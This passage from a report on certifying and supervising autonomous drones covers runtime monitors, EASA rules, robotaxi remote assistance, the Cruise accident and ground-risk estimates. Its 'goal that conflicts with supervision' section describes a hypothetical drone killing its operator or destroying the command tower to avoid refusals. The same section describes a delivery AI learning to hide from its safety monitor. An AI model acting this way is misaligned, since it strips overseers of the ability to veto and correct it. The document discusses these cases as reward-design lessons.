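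Military pilots already fly with a system that works on a similar principle. Auto-GCAS, fitted to F-16 fighters, overrules the complex controller, usually a human pilot, when it calculates that the aircraft is about to hit the ground. DroneDJ's *When bloodthirsty AI drone ‘killed’ its human operator during tests* describes it as lifesaving and reports that pilots resisted it because it took over the controls.

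### What the monitor cannot catch

The monitor enforces only the limits someone has written down. If the rescue helicopter has landed on a road outside every stored boundary, and the drone has no rule about helicopters, the AI controller can fly the drone straight at it without triggering a switch. A drone that stays within its limits can also deliver a parcel to the wrong house or circle above a funeral for ten minutes.

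The calculation also needs correct inputs. If an attacker's false satellite signals put the drone's measured position off by 300 metres, the 10-metre allowance is far too small, and a monitor that shares the AI controller's receiver will have the same error. A separate way of finding the position would help. A drone that has lost a motor may also brake more slowly than the calculation allows for.

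Sometimes the right response to one hazard makes another worse. Stopping at the hospital boundary is sensible, but it could leave the drone directly below a descending helicopter. Engineers can add a rule for helicopters and another for deciding which hazard takes priority. But each rule makes the monitor more complicated, and its simplicity was the reason to trust it more than the AI controller. A monitor that could account for everything a remote pilot can would be as hard to verify as the AI controller.

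A monitor can also be too cautious. If it assumed a position error of 100 metres instead of 10, it would interrupt many harmless flights, and the company would then have a reason to loosen the limits. The staff at Nogales similarly came to treat console freezes as routine.

### A goal that conflicts with supervision

A monitor is easier to rely on if the AI controller has nothing to gain by bypassing it. A story about a US Air Force drone illustrates how a badly chosen goal can create such an incentive. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who headed the Air Force's AI tests and operations and had helped develop Auto-GCAS, told it at a conference in London in 2023. He described a simulated drone that earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missiles. A person had to approve each strike and sometimes refused. Hamilton said the drone killed that person in the simulation and, when the trainers took away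 points for doing so, destroyed the communication tower that carried the person's orders.

None of this happened, even in a simulation. DroneDJ reported that the Air Force denied running any such test, and Hamilton later said he had been describing a thought experiment. The story is therefore not evidence of how any real drone behaves, but its logic is easy to check with invented numbers.

Suppose each destroyed missile site earns 10 points, and the person refuses 3 strikes out of 10. An obedient drone earns 70 points, while one that kills the person earns 100. A 50-point penalty for killing the person cuts that score to 50, which is less than obedience earns. But a drone that destroys the tower still earns 100, because nobody thought to penalise that. Adding a penalty for destroying the tower would leave any other way of blocking the person's refusals unpenalised.

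A better solution is to award points only for strikes that the person has approved. Destroying the tower then earns nothing, because no approvals can get through. The drone could still earn points by making doubtful targets look more certain. A policy could learn to attack the tower only in a simulator that included a tower and modelled what happens when it is destroyed.

The same problem can arise with an unarmed delivery drone. Suppose engineers train an AI controller to arrive on time and subtract points whenever the monitor detects a helicopter and switches to the backup. The AI controller may learn to fly behind ridges, where the receiver picks up fewer signals and the monitor rarely interrupts. The engineers should instead subtract points for flying close to a helicopter, using its true position in the simulator, so that avoiding detections brings no advantage.

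### Certifying learned software

Runtime assurance reduces how much depends on the AI controller, but some learned software may still be essential. The drone in the valley might use a neural network to find helicopters in its camera images, and a simple monitor can't respond to a helicopter the network misses. An aviation authority then needs evidence that the network itself works.

Tracing requirements, which works for hand-written rules, may not fully describe the behaviour of learned software, because that behaviour depends on the data and the training, as EASA (2026) explains in a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. The agency's answer is learning assurance, which means collecting evidence about the data and the learning process as well as testing the result. For the helicopter detector, the work might look like this:

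1. **Define the task.** The company states what the detector must find and in what conditions, such as helicopters within a kilometre in daylight and light rain.
2. **Check the data.** It shows that the training pictures cover those conditions and have correct labels. If every picture shows a helicopter against the sky, the detector may miss one that has landed on a road.
3. **Test the trained network.** It measures performance on new pictures, and on pictures with problems such as glare or a dirty lens.
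4. **Connect the results to the aircraft's safety.** It works out what the drone would do if the detector missed a helicopter, and how dangerous that would be.
5. **Control changes and monitor use.** It keeps track of each version and checks whether performance gets worse in service. A retrained network needs new evidence.

A detector that misses 1 picture in 100 in tests will probably miss three in a row more often than one time in a million. That figure would be right only if the misses were independent, and a helicopter that is hard to recognise in one picture will probably be just as hard to recognise in the next, a fraction of a second later.

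Learning assurance also can't cover conditions that nobody listed in the first step. But it makes the list visible, so a safety manager can compare it with the places where the company flies. This helps to meet the tracing condition if the manager reads and understands the list.

EASA matches the amount of evidence to the risk and to how far people rely on the AI. Under its proposed rules, the authority given to an AI system also affects the requirements, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. The agency's main levels are:

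| EASA level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| 1, assistance | Helps a person to gather information or make decisions |
| 2, cooperation | Makes decisions or acts automatically under human oversight |
| 3, advanced automation | Operates with little or no intervention by a person in real time |

An autonomous delivery drone belongs at level 3, where the rules are least developed. In November 2025 EASA published its first proposed rules on trustworthy AI, which cover levels 1 and 2, as Unmanned Airspace reported. The agency did not add level 3 to its draft guidance until June 2026, when it also added reinforcement learning, the method used to train the racing drones to steer (EASA, 2026). Comments on that draft closed on 12 August.

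By September 2026 EASA had not responded to comments on the November proposal, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal is due to apply the general framework to particular parts of aviation. In the meantime, EASA applies its earlier guidance to individual projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for features that the existing rules don't cover. One project was an AI system for detecting other aircraft, which EASA's AI programme manager had said might be certified early in 2026, according to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*. Certifying that system would not settle how to approve an AI controller that flies alone.

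The UK is waiting for more experience. The Law Commission thinks the existing certification framework can handle less advanced AI but may need to be reconsidered for more advanced systems. It doesn't expect those systems to be approved for at least a decade, so it made no specific recommendation.

### Recommendation 25

Certification concerns the aircraft, but aviation law also gives duties to the pilot. For autonomous flights in the UK's "specific" category, which need permission from the CAA, the operating organisation must currently allocate a list of the remote pilot's duties. The Law Commission thought it would be difficult to assign these to a particular person, because nobody would monitor the flight or be able to intervene. Its Recommendation 25 would instead require the organisation to use a drone that can carry out these duties.

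| What the drone must be able to do | A possible technical means | The difficulty in the valley |
|---|---|---|
| Comply with the limits and conditions of its permission | Stored limits and a monitor | Avoiding the helicopter may take the drone outside its approved route |
| Avoid any risk of collision with crewed aircraft, and stop a flight that may endanger other aircraft, people, animals, the environment or property | Detection equipment, avoidance manoeuvres and automatic landing | The helicopter may be silent, and people may be standing at the landing site |
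| Obey the limits in designated zones or airspace | Flight boundaries | A zone may close after take-off |
| Follow the organisation's procedures | Written rules in the software | The procedures may not cover this situation |
| Stay away from emergency responses unless the emergency services have given permission | Digital notices of closures and permissions | Someone has to send the notice in time, and the drone has to receive it |

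A remote pilot has to notice the rescue and turn away at that moment, whereas the organisation has to act before the flight, by choosing a suitable drone. This approach is sensible because assigning a duty to someone achieves nothing if that person can't perform it.

However, some of the duties are hard to turn into engineering requirements. No detection system can avoid "any risk" of collision, so the CAA would need to set a numerical standard for acceptable performance. Deciding whether continuing a flight "may pose a risk" takes judgement, and a drone that stopped for every conceivable risk would never complete a delivery. The Commission also notes that many rules of the air depend on a pilot's discretion or on voice communication. For example, the helicopter's crew can't communicate by radio with a drone that has no way to understand them.

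Recommendation 25 supports tracking more than tracing. It makes the drone respond to reasons set out in law, but it doesn't itself require anyone at the organisation to understand how the drone does this or where it might fail. The CAA could add that requirement by withholding permission until a named employee has explained the drone's known limits.

The Commission also recommends requiring autonomous drones to carry flight data recorders, to help accident investigators. In the valley, the recorder could show whether the drone received the helicopter's signal and whether the monitor switched to the backup. Investigators would need the company's and the supplier's records to find out who knew that the drone couldn't detect a helicopter that sent no signal.

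## Remote operators of driverless cars and crewless ships

Unlike an autonomous drone, most driverless cars can get help from staff in company control rooms when the software can't resolve a situation. A new international code requires even a cargo ship with no crew to have a human master, who may be on shore. Cars and ships therefore offer evidence about how people and software can share control at a distance, although an aircraft in trouble can't stop where it is, as a car usually can.

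### Steering from a distance and giving advice

In remote driving, a person outside the vehicle steers, brakes and accelerates. In remote assistance, the software drives, and a person gives it information or suggests a path, which the software can reject. A remote assistant therefore has less control than a drone's supervisor, who can override the software.

Motional, a robotaxi company, described a typical case to the US Senate. A car meets unusual traffic controls near a pick-up point, stops and sends its plan to a remote agent. The agent approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get round the blockage. The software then checks the car's surroundings again and moves only if it finds the way clear.

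Delay matters more in remote driving than in remote assistance. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. A car at 50 km/h travels about 4 metres in that time. A remote assistant's advice can arrive later than that without causing a crash, because the software is still driving or has already stopped the car.

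Remote assistance also makes hijacking harder. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, explains that Aurora's driverless trucks accept no remote steering, braking or acceleration, so neither employees nor hackers can drive one from outside. A hacker might still send bad advice, but the truck could reject it.

### What the companies disclosed

The public knew little about these control rooms until February 2026, when Democratic senator Markey questioned seven companies about them. A day later, Waymo's chief safety officer told a Senate hearing that some of the company's remote assistants work in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The table combines the companies' letters with figures they later gave Markey's staff.

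| Company | Where the remote staff work | Their power over the vehicle | One-way delay in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | Texas, Pennsylvania | Advice only | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Michigan | Advice only | Usually 100–140, at worst 500 |
| Motional | Nevada | Advice only | 300 from the car, 80 to it |
| Nuro | United States | Advice only | 200 |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Advice, and direct control at up to 10 mph | Not disclosed |
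| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | Advice, and a tool to move a stopped car at 2 mph | 150 in the US, 250 abroad |
| Zoox | United States | Advice only | At worst 333 |

Tesla is the only one of the seven that allows remote driving. Its staff may take direct control only from a standstill and only after everything else has failed. This lets them move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it. Waymo has a tool that comes close to remote driving, which lets a specially trained agent prompt a car stopped beside the shoulder of a fast road to creep forward at a fixed steering angle. Waymo told Markey in February that nobody had used the tool outside training.

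Waymo (2026) reports the clearest staffing figure, about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about one agent for every 43 cars, but the ratio isn't a fan-out (the number of vehicles one person can supervise), because the agents don't watch particular cars and some cars are parked.

The same figures give an upper limit on how much help the cars get. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, and Waymo's cars make over 400,000 trips in that time. The agents can therefore spend at most about 1.8 minutes on an average trip, which would be enough for ten answers if each took ten seconds.

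All seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene. Waymo said its software resolves most requests before an agent answers, and that the number per mile has fallen. Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. This suggests its software has improved at avoiding obstacles, but the total number of interactions could still have risen.

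The office of Senator Edward J. Markey presents the companies' secrecy as a reason to doubt that the cars are autonomous. It would be a stronger reason to doubt the companies' staffing plans, since a car that often asks for advice could still be driving safely by itself. To judge whether 70 people are enough, regulators need to know how often cars ask for help and how long the longest waits are. Markey's office announced a bill that would set standards for delay and for the location and qualifications of remote staff, and would require companies to report on the staff's work.

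### When the advice is wrong

Every company assured Markey that its software would ignore dangerous advice. Waymo gave the example of a car that delayed following a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross that route.

The NTSB found that another Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with an extended stop sign after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. Markey's office asked whether the assistant had a US driving licence, which Waymo doesn't require of its staff abroad, and whether a slow connection had contributed.

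A driverless car can check whether a path suggested by a remote operator would hit a cyclist, because its own sensors detect the cyclist. But when the operator has to interpret a sign or signal because the software can't, the car has little to check the answer against. Leaving the final decision to the software therefore protects people better from a badly drawn path than from a wrong answer. Drone companies would have the same problem if an AI controller relied on a person to tell it whether a landing site was closed.

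### Stopping, drifting and coming down

A fallback is what a vehicle does when its software can't continue normally. Car companies aim for a "minimal risk condition", usually a stop at the side of the road. The new code for autonomous ships from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, defines a "fallback state" as one that designers specify in advance for when a ship can't stay within its planned operating limits. The code is in the *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th Session* (2026).

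| Vehicle | Possible fallback | How long it can last | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Stop in the lane or pull over | Hours | Other traffic, or someone close to the car |
| Ship | Anchor, hold position with the engines, or drift | Hours or days, depending on the place | Rocks, shallow water and other ships |
| Drone that can hover | Hover, then land | Minutes, until the battery runs low | People and traffic below |
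| Fixed-wing drone | Circle, then land | Until the fuel or battery runs low | People and traffic below |

A car braking hard from 50 km/h stops within about three seconds. A ship drifting at 2 km/h towards rocks 10 km away takes five hours to reach them, long enough for someone on shore to work out what is wrong. A drone hovering with ten minutes of battery left has to use some of that time to reach a landing site.

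Under the code, a ship should have more than one independent fallback available at any time, depending on the risk assessment, because one fallback may not suit every failure. Its anchor should work automatically or by remote command, although it is no use in very deep water. Entering a fallback shouldn't create an intolerable risk, and if the ship can't stay in one, the company needs a further emergency plan.

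### The Cruise accident

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Fortune (2024) reported that the car's software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and started to pull over while she was trapped underneath. The car dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) and seriously injured her. In its summary, Cruise called the robotaxi's initial impact with her unavoidable.

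The dragging was avoidable, because the car had already stopped and would have done no further harm by staying there. Pulling over is often sensible after a minor collision, since a car left in a traffic lane may cause another one, but here the software applied that rule to a wrong description of the scene. A rule to stop when unsure could have helped only if the software had detected that its description might be wrong.

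A safer rule would keep the car still after it hits something until a person has looked at the camera images. Waymo says its remote staff usually answer within seconds, so the delay would be short. However, Waymo told Markey that its cars are designed to pull over after a collision "with or without" confirmation from a person. Waymo's software may have other ways to detect someone under the car.

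Waiting for a remote operator wouldn't always work, because someone under the car might be outside the cameras' view or the connection might fail. A sensor beneath the car would help in both cases. Without one, a car that had lost its connection would have to either stay in traffic or move without any check of what was underneath.

Cruise's handling of the accident made matters worse. Fortune reported that the company initially told some regulators only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman. SiliconANGLE's *No intentional deception found in Cruise’s handling of October accident* (2024) reports that California's regulators later suspended Cruise's permits. OPB's *GM’s driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024) reports that Cruise paused its driverless service everywhere and its chief executive resigned. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel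 to investigate. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, pointed out that the firm's clients included both Cruise and GM, and that its report covered Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of GM's.

A driverless car has no driver for the police to question at the scene, so investigators depend heavily on the company's recordings. The same will be true of autonomous drones, which is a good reason to give investigators direct access to the flight data.

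### Robotaxis that block the road

If the Cruise car had stayed where it was, it would have blocked a lane. That would have done much less harm than dragging someone, but the harm grows when many cars stop. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, the traffic lights failed and Waymo cars stopped in the streets. Waymo later said that its cars can treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request for a person to confirm, and that a surge of these requests had delayed the answers.

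As with the ten drones in the storm, many cars needed help at once. They could at least wait safely for an answer, though they held up other people, possibly including ambulance crews.

Companies could reduce the blockages by letting the software proceed with less certainty, but then some cars would cross junctions when they should have waited. They could instead employ more assistants, or give them more power to move a stopped car. Tesla's remote driving and Waymo's 2 mph tool are attempts to give them that power, and Motional can send staff to the car, but none of these would help a drone with two minutes of battery left.

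### The licensed operator and the ship's master

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows for journeys with "no user in charge", in which nobody in the vehicle is responsible for driving it. A licensed operator, normally a company, has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. An "authorised self-driving entity", which may be the same company, is responsible for how the vehicle drives. The Act leaves the detailed conditions of the operator's licence to regulations.

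Under the Act, a car travels autonomously if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it with a view to immediate intervention. The test in UK drone law is whether a responsible person is able to intervene. Someone who could override a drone but looks at the screen only when an alarm sounds would therefore be its remote pilot, while a car supervised in the same way would still be travelling autonomously.

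This difference could matter if a drone company copied Waymo's arrangement. An employee who can only answer the software's questions, and whose suggestions the software may reject, can't change the drone's course whenever they choose. On a literal reading, the drone would have no remote pilot and its flight would be autonomous, even with staff in a control room.

The IMO's code makes an individual responsible instead. Every ship it covers should have a human master with the means to intervene when necessary, however much the software does. The master may be in a control centre on shore, but should be on board if other people are. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one should be responsible at a time. A new master should have enough time to understand the situation before taking over.

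Under the code, the master's override should be simple, take effect immediately and be independent of the system it overrides. If the connection fails, the remote master can't use the override, so the ship enters a fallback state when necessary. The code therefore allows temporary loss of human control, as drone rules do when a drone loses its link, but not a voyage planned without anyone able to intervene.

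Requiring each ship to have one master doesn't necessarily stop a master from taking charge of several ships. The code deals with this partly by requiring a centre that runs several ships to have an approved staffing plan covering all of them. Adding a second ship to a centre approved for one may also require a new review. This is close to the Law Commission's approach to drone fleets, which sets no fixed ratio and leaves the regulator to assess each operation.

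The code is voluntary for now. The IMO adopted it in May 2026, and it took effect for cargo ships on 1 July, as IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) explains. In December 2026, the IMO is scheduled to work on a trial period for countries to gain experience with the code. It expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030, which would come into force in January 2032.

A master gives other ships and the authorities one person to deal with, but the master may have little influence over the software or the number of staff. A licensed company controls both, though in a large company it can become unclear who is responsible. The two arrangements could be combined for drones, with a company responsible for the system and a named person on duty for each flight.

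### What drone companies can copy

The lesson of the Cruise accident applies to drones on the ground. A drone that has landed unexpectedly or hit something should keep its motors off until a person has checked that nobody is close to the rotors. Taking off again to reach a better landing site could injure someone who has come to help.

A drone's software can also ask a person for advice, but it has to set a deadline for the answer. Suppose the drone has six minutes of usable battery and needs four to reach a safe landing site. It can wait up to two minutes for an answer before it has to leave for the site. A robotaxi can stop before its software asks for help, but a drone uses battery while it waits, so its software has to recognise the problem while there is still enough charge for another option.

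Waymo's staffing figures are therefore a poor guide for drone companies. Seventy people may be enough for 3,000 cars because a car can stay parked if no operator responds. A drone company with the same ratio would need aircraft that could nearly always find a safe landing place on their own, and a crowded city may not have one within reach.

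## The risk to people on the ground

A drone that can't reach a safe landing place comes down wherever it is. Whether this kills anyone depends on how many people are below, whether they are indoors and how hard the drone hits. Ground risk is the expected harm to people on the ground, usually measured per flight hour. Replacing the remote pilot could make each flight less dangerous and still lead to more deaths, because cheaper flights mean more flying.

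### Expected deaths per flight hour

A simple estimate multiplies five numbers:

expected deaths per flight hour = crash rate × people per square metre × area struck × share unsheltered × chance that a hit kills

The area struck is the patch of ground where the drone would hit a standing person. The share unsheltered is the proportion of people with no roof or vehicle to protect them. The inputs below are illustrative and don't describe any real drone.

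| Factor | Illustrative value |
|---|---|
| Crash rate | 0.0001 an hour (one crash in 10,000 hours) |
| People below | 2,000 per square kilometre, or 0.002 per square metre |
| Area struck | 10 square metres |
| Share unsheltered | 0.25 |
| Chance that a hit kills | 0.5 |

0.0001 × 0.002 × 10 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.00000025

At a rate of one death per four million flight hours, the expected number of deaths in a million hours is 0.25, and the chance that at least one person dies is about 22%.

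An AI controller mainly affects the crash rate. If it halves that rate, the expected number of deaths in a million flight hours falls from 0.25 to 0.125. But a company that no longer pays a pilot for each drone can afford to fly more. If flying grows tenfold, to ten million hours, the expected number of deaths rises to 1.25, five times the original figure, despite the lower crash rate.

Drone companies hope for much more than tenfold growth. Amazon was making nearly 6,000 drone deliveries a day in November 2026, or about 2.2 million a year, according to Mint's *FAA launches probe after Amazon delivery drone strikes Michigan home garage*. CNA's *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona* reports a company goal of 500 million a year by the end of 2030. If each flight took ten minutes, the drones would fly 83 million hours a year, and about 21 people would die each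 year at the illustrative rate. Amazon may miss its goal, and its real rate may be much lower, but the FAA's strategy report *Drone Normalization* (2026) also predicts that demand for drone services will keep rising.

### One fault in a thousand drones

In the example, each crash kills an average of 0.0025 people. A software fault that brought down 1,000 such drones at once would kill an average of 2.5 people, with about a 92% chance of at least one death.

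A thousand drones crashing on the same morning would cause the same expected number of deaths as a thousand separate crashes. But if the crashes happened one at a time, the company could ground the fleet after the first few and look for the cause. Remote pilots mostly make mistakes separately, whereas drones with the same AI controller can all make the same mistake at the same time.

This happened on a small scale at Amazon's test range in Pendleton, Oregon, on 16 December 2024. A delivery drone flying in light rain cut power to its propellers 66 metres above the ground and fell. Four minutes later, another did the same at 56 metres. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025) explains that a software update had made rain more likely to confuse the drones' lidar, a sensor that measures height with laser pulses. The false readings indicated that the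 drones were on the ground, so the software shut down the motors. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* gives the official probable cause, which also includes an altitude error "from a recent software update".

Amazon's previous model, the MK27, had a laser sensor and two switches on its underside that closed on contact with the ground. Its software concluded that the drone had landed only if two of these three sensors agreed. Rain that confuses the laser wouldn't close the switches, so the laser and the switches were unlikely to fail together. Amazon left the switches off the newer MK30, and people familiar with the drone said the switches might have prevented the crashes. Amazon called this reporting misleading and said it had found ways to replicate the missing sensors.

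Drones can also share a fault that isn't in their software. On 1 October 2025, two Amazon drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, nine minutes apart. NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA* (2025), an unofficial copy of the investigators' factual report, gives the sequence:

1. At about 06:58, ground staff scanned the area for obstacles and found none in the way. Their next scan was due around midday.
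2. Between 07:30 and 08:00, workers put up the crane. It reached a height of about 60 metres, and the drones' planned height was about 61.
3. At 09:49, the first drone hit it.
4. At 09:56, the second drone left the delivery centre. It hit the crane about two minutes later.

Amazon told CNA that neither the drones nor their technology was at fault, and it introduced extra inspections for obstacles such as cranes. An inspection helps only if it takes place after the crane goes up. The company could also have grounded all flights in the area as soon as the first drone disappeared. Software could have done this in the seven minutes before the second drone departed, even if nobody yet knew about the crane. The second drone's battery broke loose and burned on the ground, a danger the formula leaves out.

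### How SORA grades ground risk

Some inputs to the formula are hard to measure, so aviation authorities in the EU, Canada, Australia and elsewhere use a method that grades the risk instead. JARUS's *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024) sets out version 2.5 of this method, and EASA's *Annex to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) describes its ten steps for European organisations. The parts that matter most for people below are:

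1. The organisation finds its ground risk class, on a scale from 1 to 10. The class depends on the drone's size, its top speed and the population density of the area where it may fly, including a buffer around that area.
2. It lowers the class if it has measures that protect people below.
3. It combines the result with a separate grade for the risk of hitting other aircraft. This gives one of six assurance levels.
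4. It shows that it meets the safety objectives for that level, and that the drone is sufficiently unlikely to stray outside its permitted area.

CAA Norway's *Select intrinsic Ground Risk Class* gives the starting classes. These are the columns for smaller drones:

| People per square kilometre | Up to 1 m across and 25 m/s | Up to 3 m and 35 m/s | Up to 8 m and 75 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled ground area | 1 | 1 | 2 |
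| Under 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Under 50 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Under 500 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Under 5,000 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Under 50,000 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Over 50,000 | 7 | 8 | Not covered |

At the example's density of 2,000 people per square kilometre, a drone less than a metre across is in class 5 and a two-metre delivery drone is in class 6. From the "Under 5" row to the "Under 50,000" row, each step down the table multiplies the density by ten and adds one class. Each step up in size category also adds one class, because a larger drone strikes a larger area. EASA's *Guidelines for the calculation of the critical area of Unmanned Aircrafts* gives this area as 8 square metres for the smallest category, 80 for the next and 800 for the third. Each class therefore represents roughly ten times as many people hit per crash as the class below. EASA cautioned that these areas may be too conservative for some drones.

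The ground risk class doesn't depend on the crash rate or the number of flights. The assurance levels address the crash rate indirectly, because riskier flights must meet stricter objectives. But a company that grows from ten drones to a thousand keeps the same class, even if one update could bring them all down. An authority that wants to limit total deaths, or deaths in a single event, has to look at the whole fleet as well.

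In version 2.5, JARUS also moved the credit for flying within a pilot's sight from the starting table to the list of protective measures. The credit makes sense because a person who can see the drone and the people below can steer it away from them. A company that replaces this person with an AI controller and flies the drone out of everyone's sight has to get its reduction from other measures. The new version no longer gives a reduction for an emergency response plan.

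### Parachutes, routes and lighter frames

A parachute makes a falling drone less likely to kill someone it hits, but this applies only to the part hanging beneath the parachute. An accident in Balbriggan, near Dublin, on 14 July 2022 shows both the benefit and the limit. Ireland's Air Accident Investigation Unit reported on it in *Accident Unmanned Aircraft, GEN 3.8 Tankardstown, Balbriggan, Co. Dublin* (2024), and The Irish Times' *Man injured by fallen drone propeller while mowing lawn, investigators say* (2024) names the company involved as Manna.

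The 23.6 kg delivery drone was flying at 71 metres when a propeller blade came off. Its software steadied it, and the drone held its height for about 20 seconds. Vibration then disrupted the main flight computer, and a motor failed. The drone began an automatic return but sank faster and faster, until the software stopped the remaining motors and released the parachute. The parachute slowed the fall from as much as 8.5 metres a second to 4.9.

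The drone hit the ground with about 280 joules of impact energy, which is half its mass times its speed squared. A free fall from 71 metres would have given it about 16,400 joules, ignoring air resistance. The parachute couldn't slow the loose blade, which cut the head of a man who was mowing his lawn. Another fragment hit a man walking his dogs but didn't injure him.

The drone's remote pilot could take manual control, but only about five seconds passed between the first warning on the pilot's tablet and the message that the parachute had opened. The blade had come off because a bolt cracked from metal fatigue, and Manna believed that its staff had overtightened the bolt. Neither a pilot nor an AI controller could have kept the blade on, so replacing the pilot wouldn't change how often such accidents happen. Manna later redesigned the propeller hub so that a broken bolt wouldn't release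 a blade.

Routing reduces the number of people below. Manna's staff planned paths that avoided gatherings and sensitive places such as schools. They also sent an observer to each delivery address to call off the delivery if necessary. In the formula, flying over 200 people per square kilometre instead of 2,000 cuts expected deaths by 90%, or by 80% if the detour doubles the length of the flight. An AI controller could improve on a stored route by turning away from a crowd, if its sensors detect it.

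A lighter drone does less damage and is less likely to break through a roof. Under SORA, a drone that weighs no more than 250 grams and flies no faster than 25 metres a second is in class 1 wherever it flies. An organisation can lower a heavier drone's class by one if the drone is unlikely to penetrate an ordinary house and stays away from large open-air crowds. One class represents a factor of ten, so this is a larger reduction than in the worked example, where the factor of 0.25 divides the deaths by four.

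A 250-gram drone can't carry much shopping, however. Javed reports in *Amazon delivery drone crashes into Huntington Woods neighborhood after hitting fiber-optic cable* that Amazon's MK30 weighs just under 80 pounds (36 kg) empty and carries up to five pounds. Its propellers are also more exposed than the MK27's, which Amazon enclosed partly to protect people and pets in gardens. The MK30 was meant to stay out of their reach by releasing parcels from about four metres up.

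### Accidents and flight totals

Thin cables are a recurring danger for delivery drones. In Waco, Texas, in November 2025, an Amazon drone clipped an internet cable after a delivery and made an automatic emergency landing, according to FOX Business' *Amazon investigated by FAA after delivery drone strikes internet cable*. On 20 November 2026, another hit a fibre-optic cable as it climbed away from a house in Huntington Woods, Michigan, lost a propeller and came down on the neighbour's garage. The customer, Jim Brennan, said he had realised the drone was under a wire and would hit it on the way up. Javed reports that a pilot monitors these drones, so supervision alone doesn't prevent such collisions.

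Pilots who fly by camera can miss cables too. In May 2026, a small drone struck a high-voltage line it was surveying in Sutton, Greater London. The UK's air accident investigators, AAIB (2026), found that the pilot had relied on an automatic obstacle avoidance system that wasn't designed to detect power lines. The camera view also gave the pilot too little information to keep clear of the line.

Other drones have hit buildings. SlashGear's *Direct Delivery* describes an Amazon drone that struck an apartment block in Richardson, Texas, in February 2026, injuring no one. In June 2023, a delivery drone in Balbriggan hit a building while descending to delivery height. Its parachute opened and it came down in a clear area, with no reported injuries, according to the AAIU's *Final Report* (2026).

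Many of these accidents happened beside homes, as a drone arrived or left. The formula treats a crash as equally likely at any point in the flight and uses one average population density. If crashes cluster around deliveries, the number of people in the garden matters more than the town's average density, and the customer may well be outside watching.

A list of accidents is a poor measure of safety without the number of hours flown. Amazon told reporters that its drones had delivered hundreds of thousands of packages in 2026 by late November. If that means between 200,000 and 900,000 flights of ten minutes each, the drones flew between 33,000 and 150,000 hours. With the two Amazon crashes already mentioned for that year, the rate is between 1.3 and 6 crashes per 100,000 hours, compared with 10 in the worked example.

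The real rate is probably higher, because some crashes never become public. The FAA told Javed that companies must report accidents that cause serious injury or more than $500 of damage to property other than the drone. FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reports that the NTSB decided not to investigate the Waco accident. In Ireland, the AAIU learned of the 2022 accident from social media.

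Companies also describe their accidents in different ways. Manna called the 2022 parachute descent "a controlled landing" and not a crash, and Amazon said the Huntington Woods drone had landed on a garage. To compare two companies fairly, both would need to use the same definition of a crash and publish their flight hours. Military losses can't replace this data, since armed forces fly much larger drones in far more dangerous conditions.

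### What counts as equivalent safety

The Law Commission wants drone flights to have an "equivalent level of safety" to crewed flight. The meaning of this standard depends on how the two are compared. Much of aviation safety is about protecting the people on board, and a delivery drone carries nobody. For people below, the standard could mean that an hour of drone flying should kill no more of them than an hour of crewed flying. The Commission points out that drones pose a greater risk of damage on the ground because they fly lower.

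People below might prefer to compare the drone with the van that would otherwise bring the parcel. Manna's website calls its drones a safer alternative because they reduce traffic and road crashes. Whether they are safer can depend on whether deaths are counted per hour or per delivery. If a drone makes six deliveries an hour and a van makes twenty, and both cause the same number of deaths per hour, the van causes less than a third as many deaths per delivery as the drone. At the illustrative rate, the drone kills one person per 24 million deliveries. To support its claim, Manna would need a comparable figure for vans in the same town, including the van journeys that its drones don't replace.

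The best way to judge whether an AI controller should replace a remote pilot is to compare the same drone on the same routes with and without the pilot. Otherwise, a better parachute or a route over fewer people could hide the added risk from a worse controller. Even if the AI matches the pilot's rate of deaths per flight hour, total deaths could still grow with the number of flights. An authority could therefore limit both the rate and the expected number of deaths per year.

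### The rule of three

Suppose that an authority accepts 0.00000025 deaths an hour as equivalent. A company can't show that it meets this standard just by flying for a year without killing anyone, because a much more dangerous drone would probably do the same if it flew only a few thousand hours. The rule of three gives the number of hours needed. If nobody dies in n hours, the company can claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below:

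3 / n

The rule comes from the chance of seeing no deaths. At a true rate of r per hour, that chance is e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when r × n is about 3. If the rate were 3/n or higher, a company would have at most a one-in-twenty chance of getting through the n hours without a death. For the standard in the example:

n = 3 / 0.00000025 = 12,000,000 hours

Amazon would need about 33 years to collect the evidence with 6,000 ten-minute flights a day, and less than eight weeks at its goal of 500 million deliveries a year. But it could collect the evidence that quickly only by exposing a very large number of people to a drone whose safety it hadn't yet shown.

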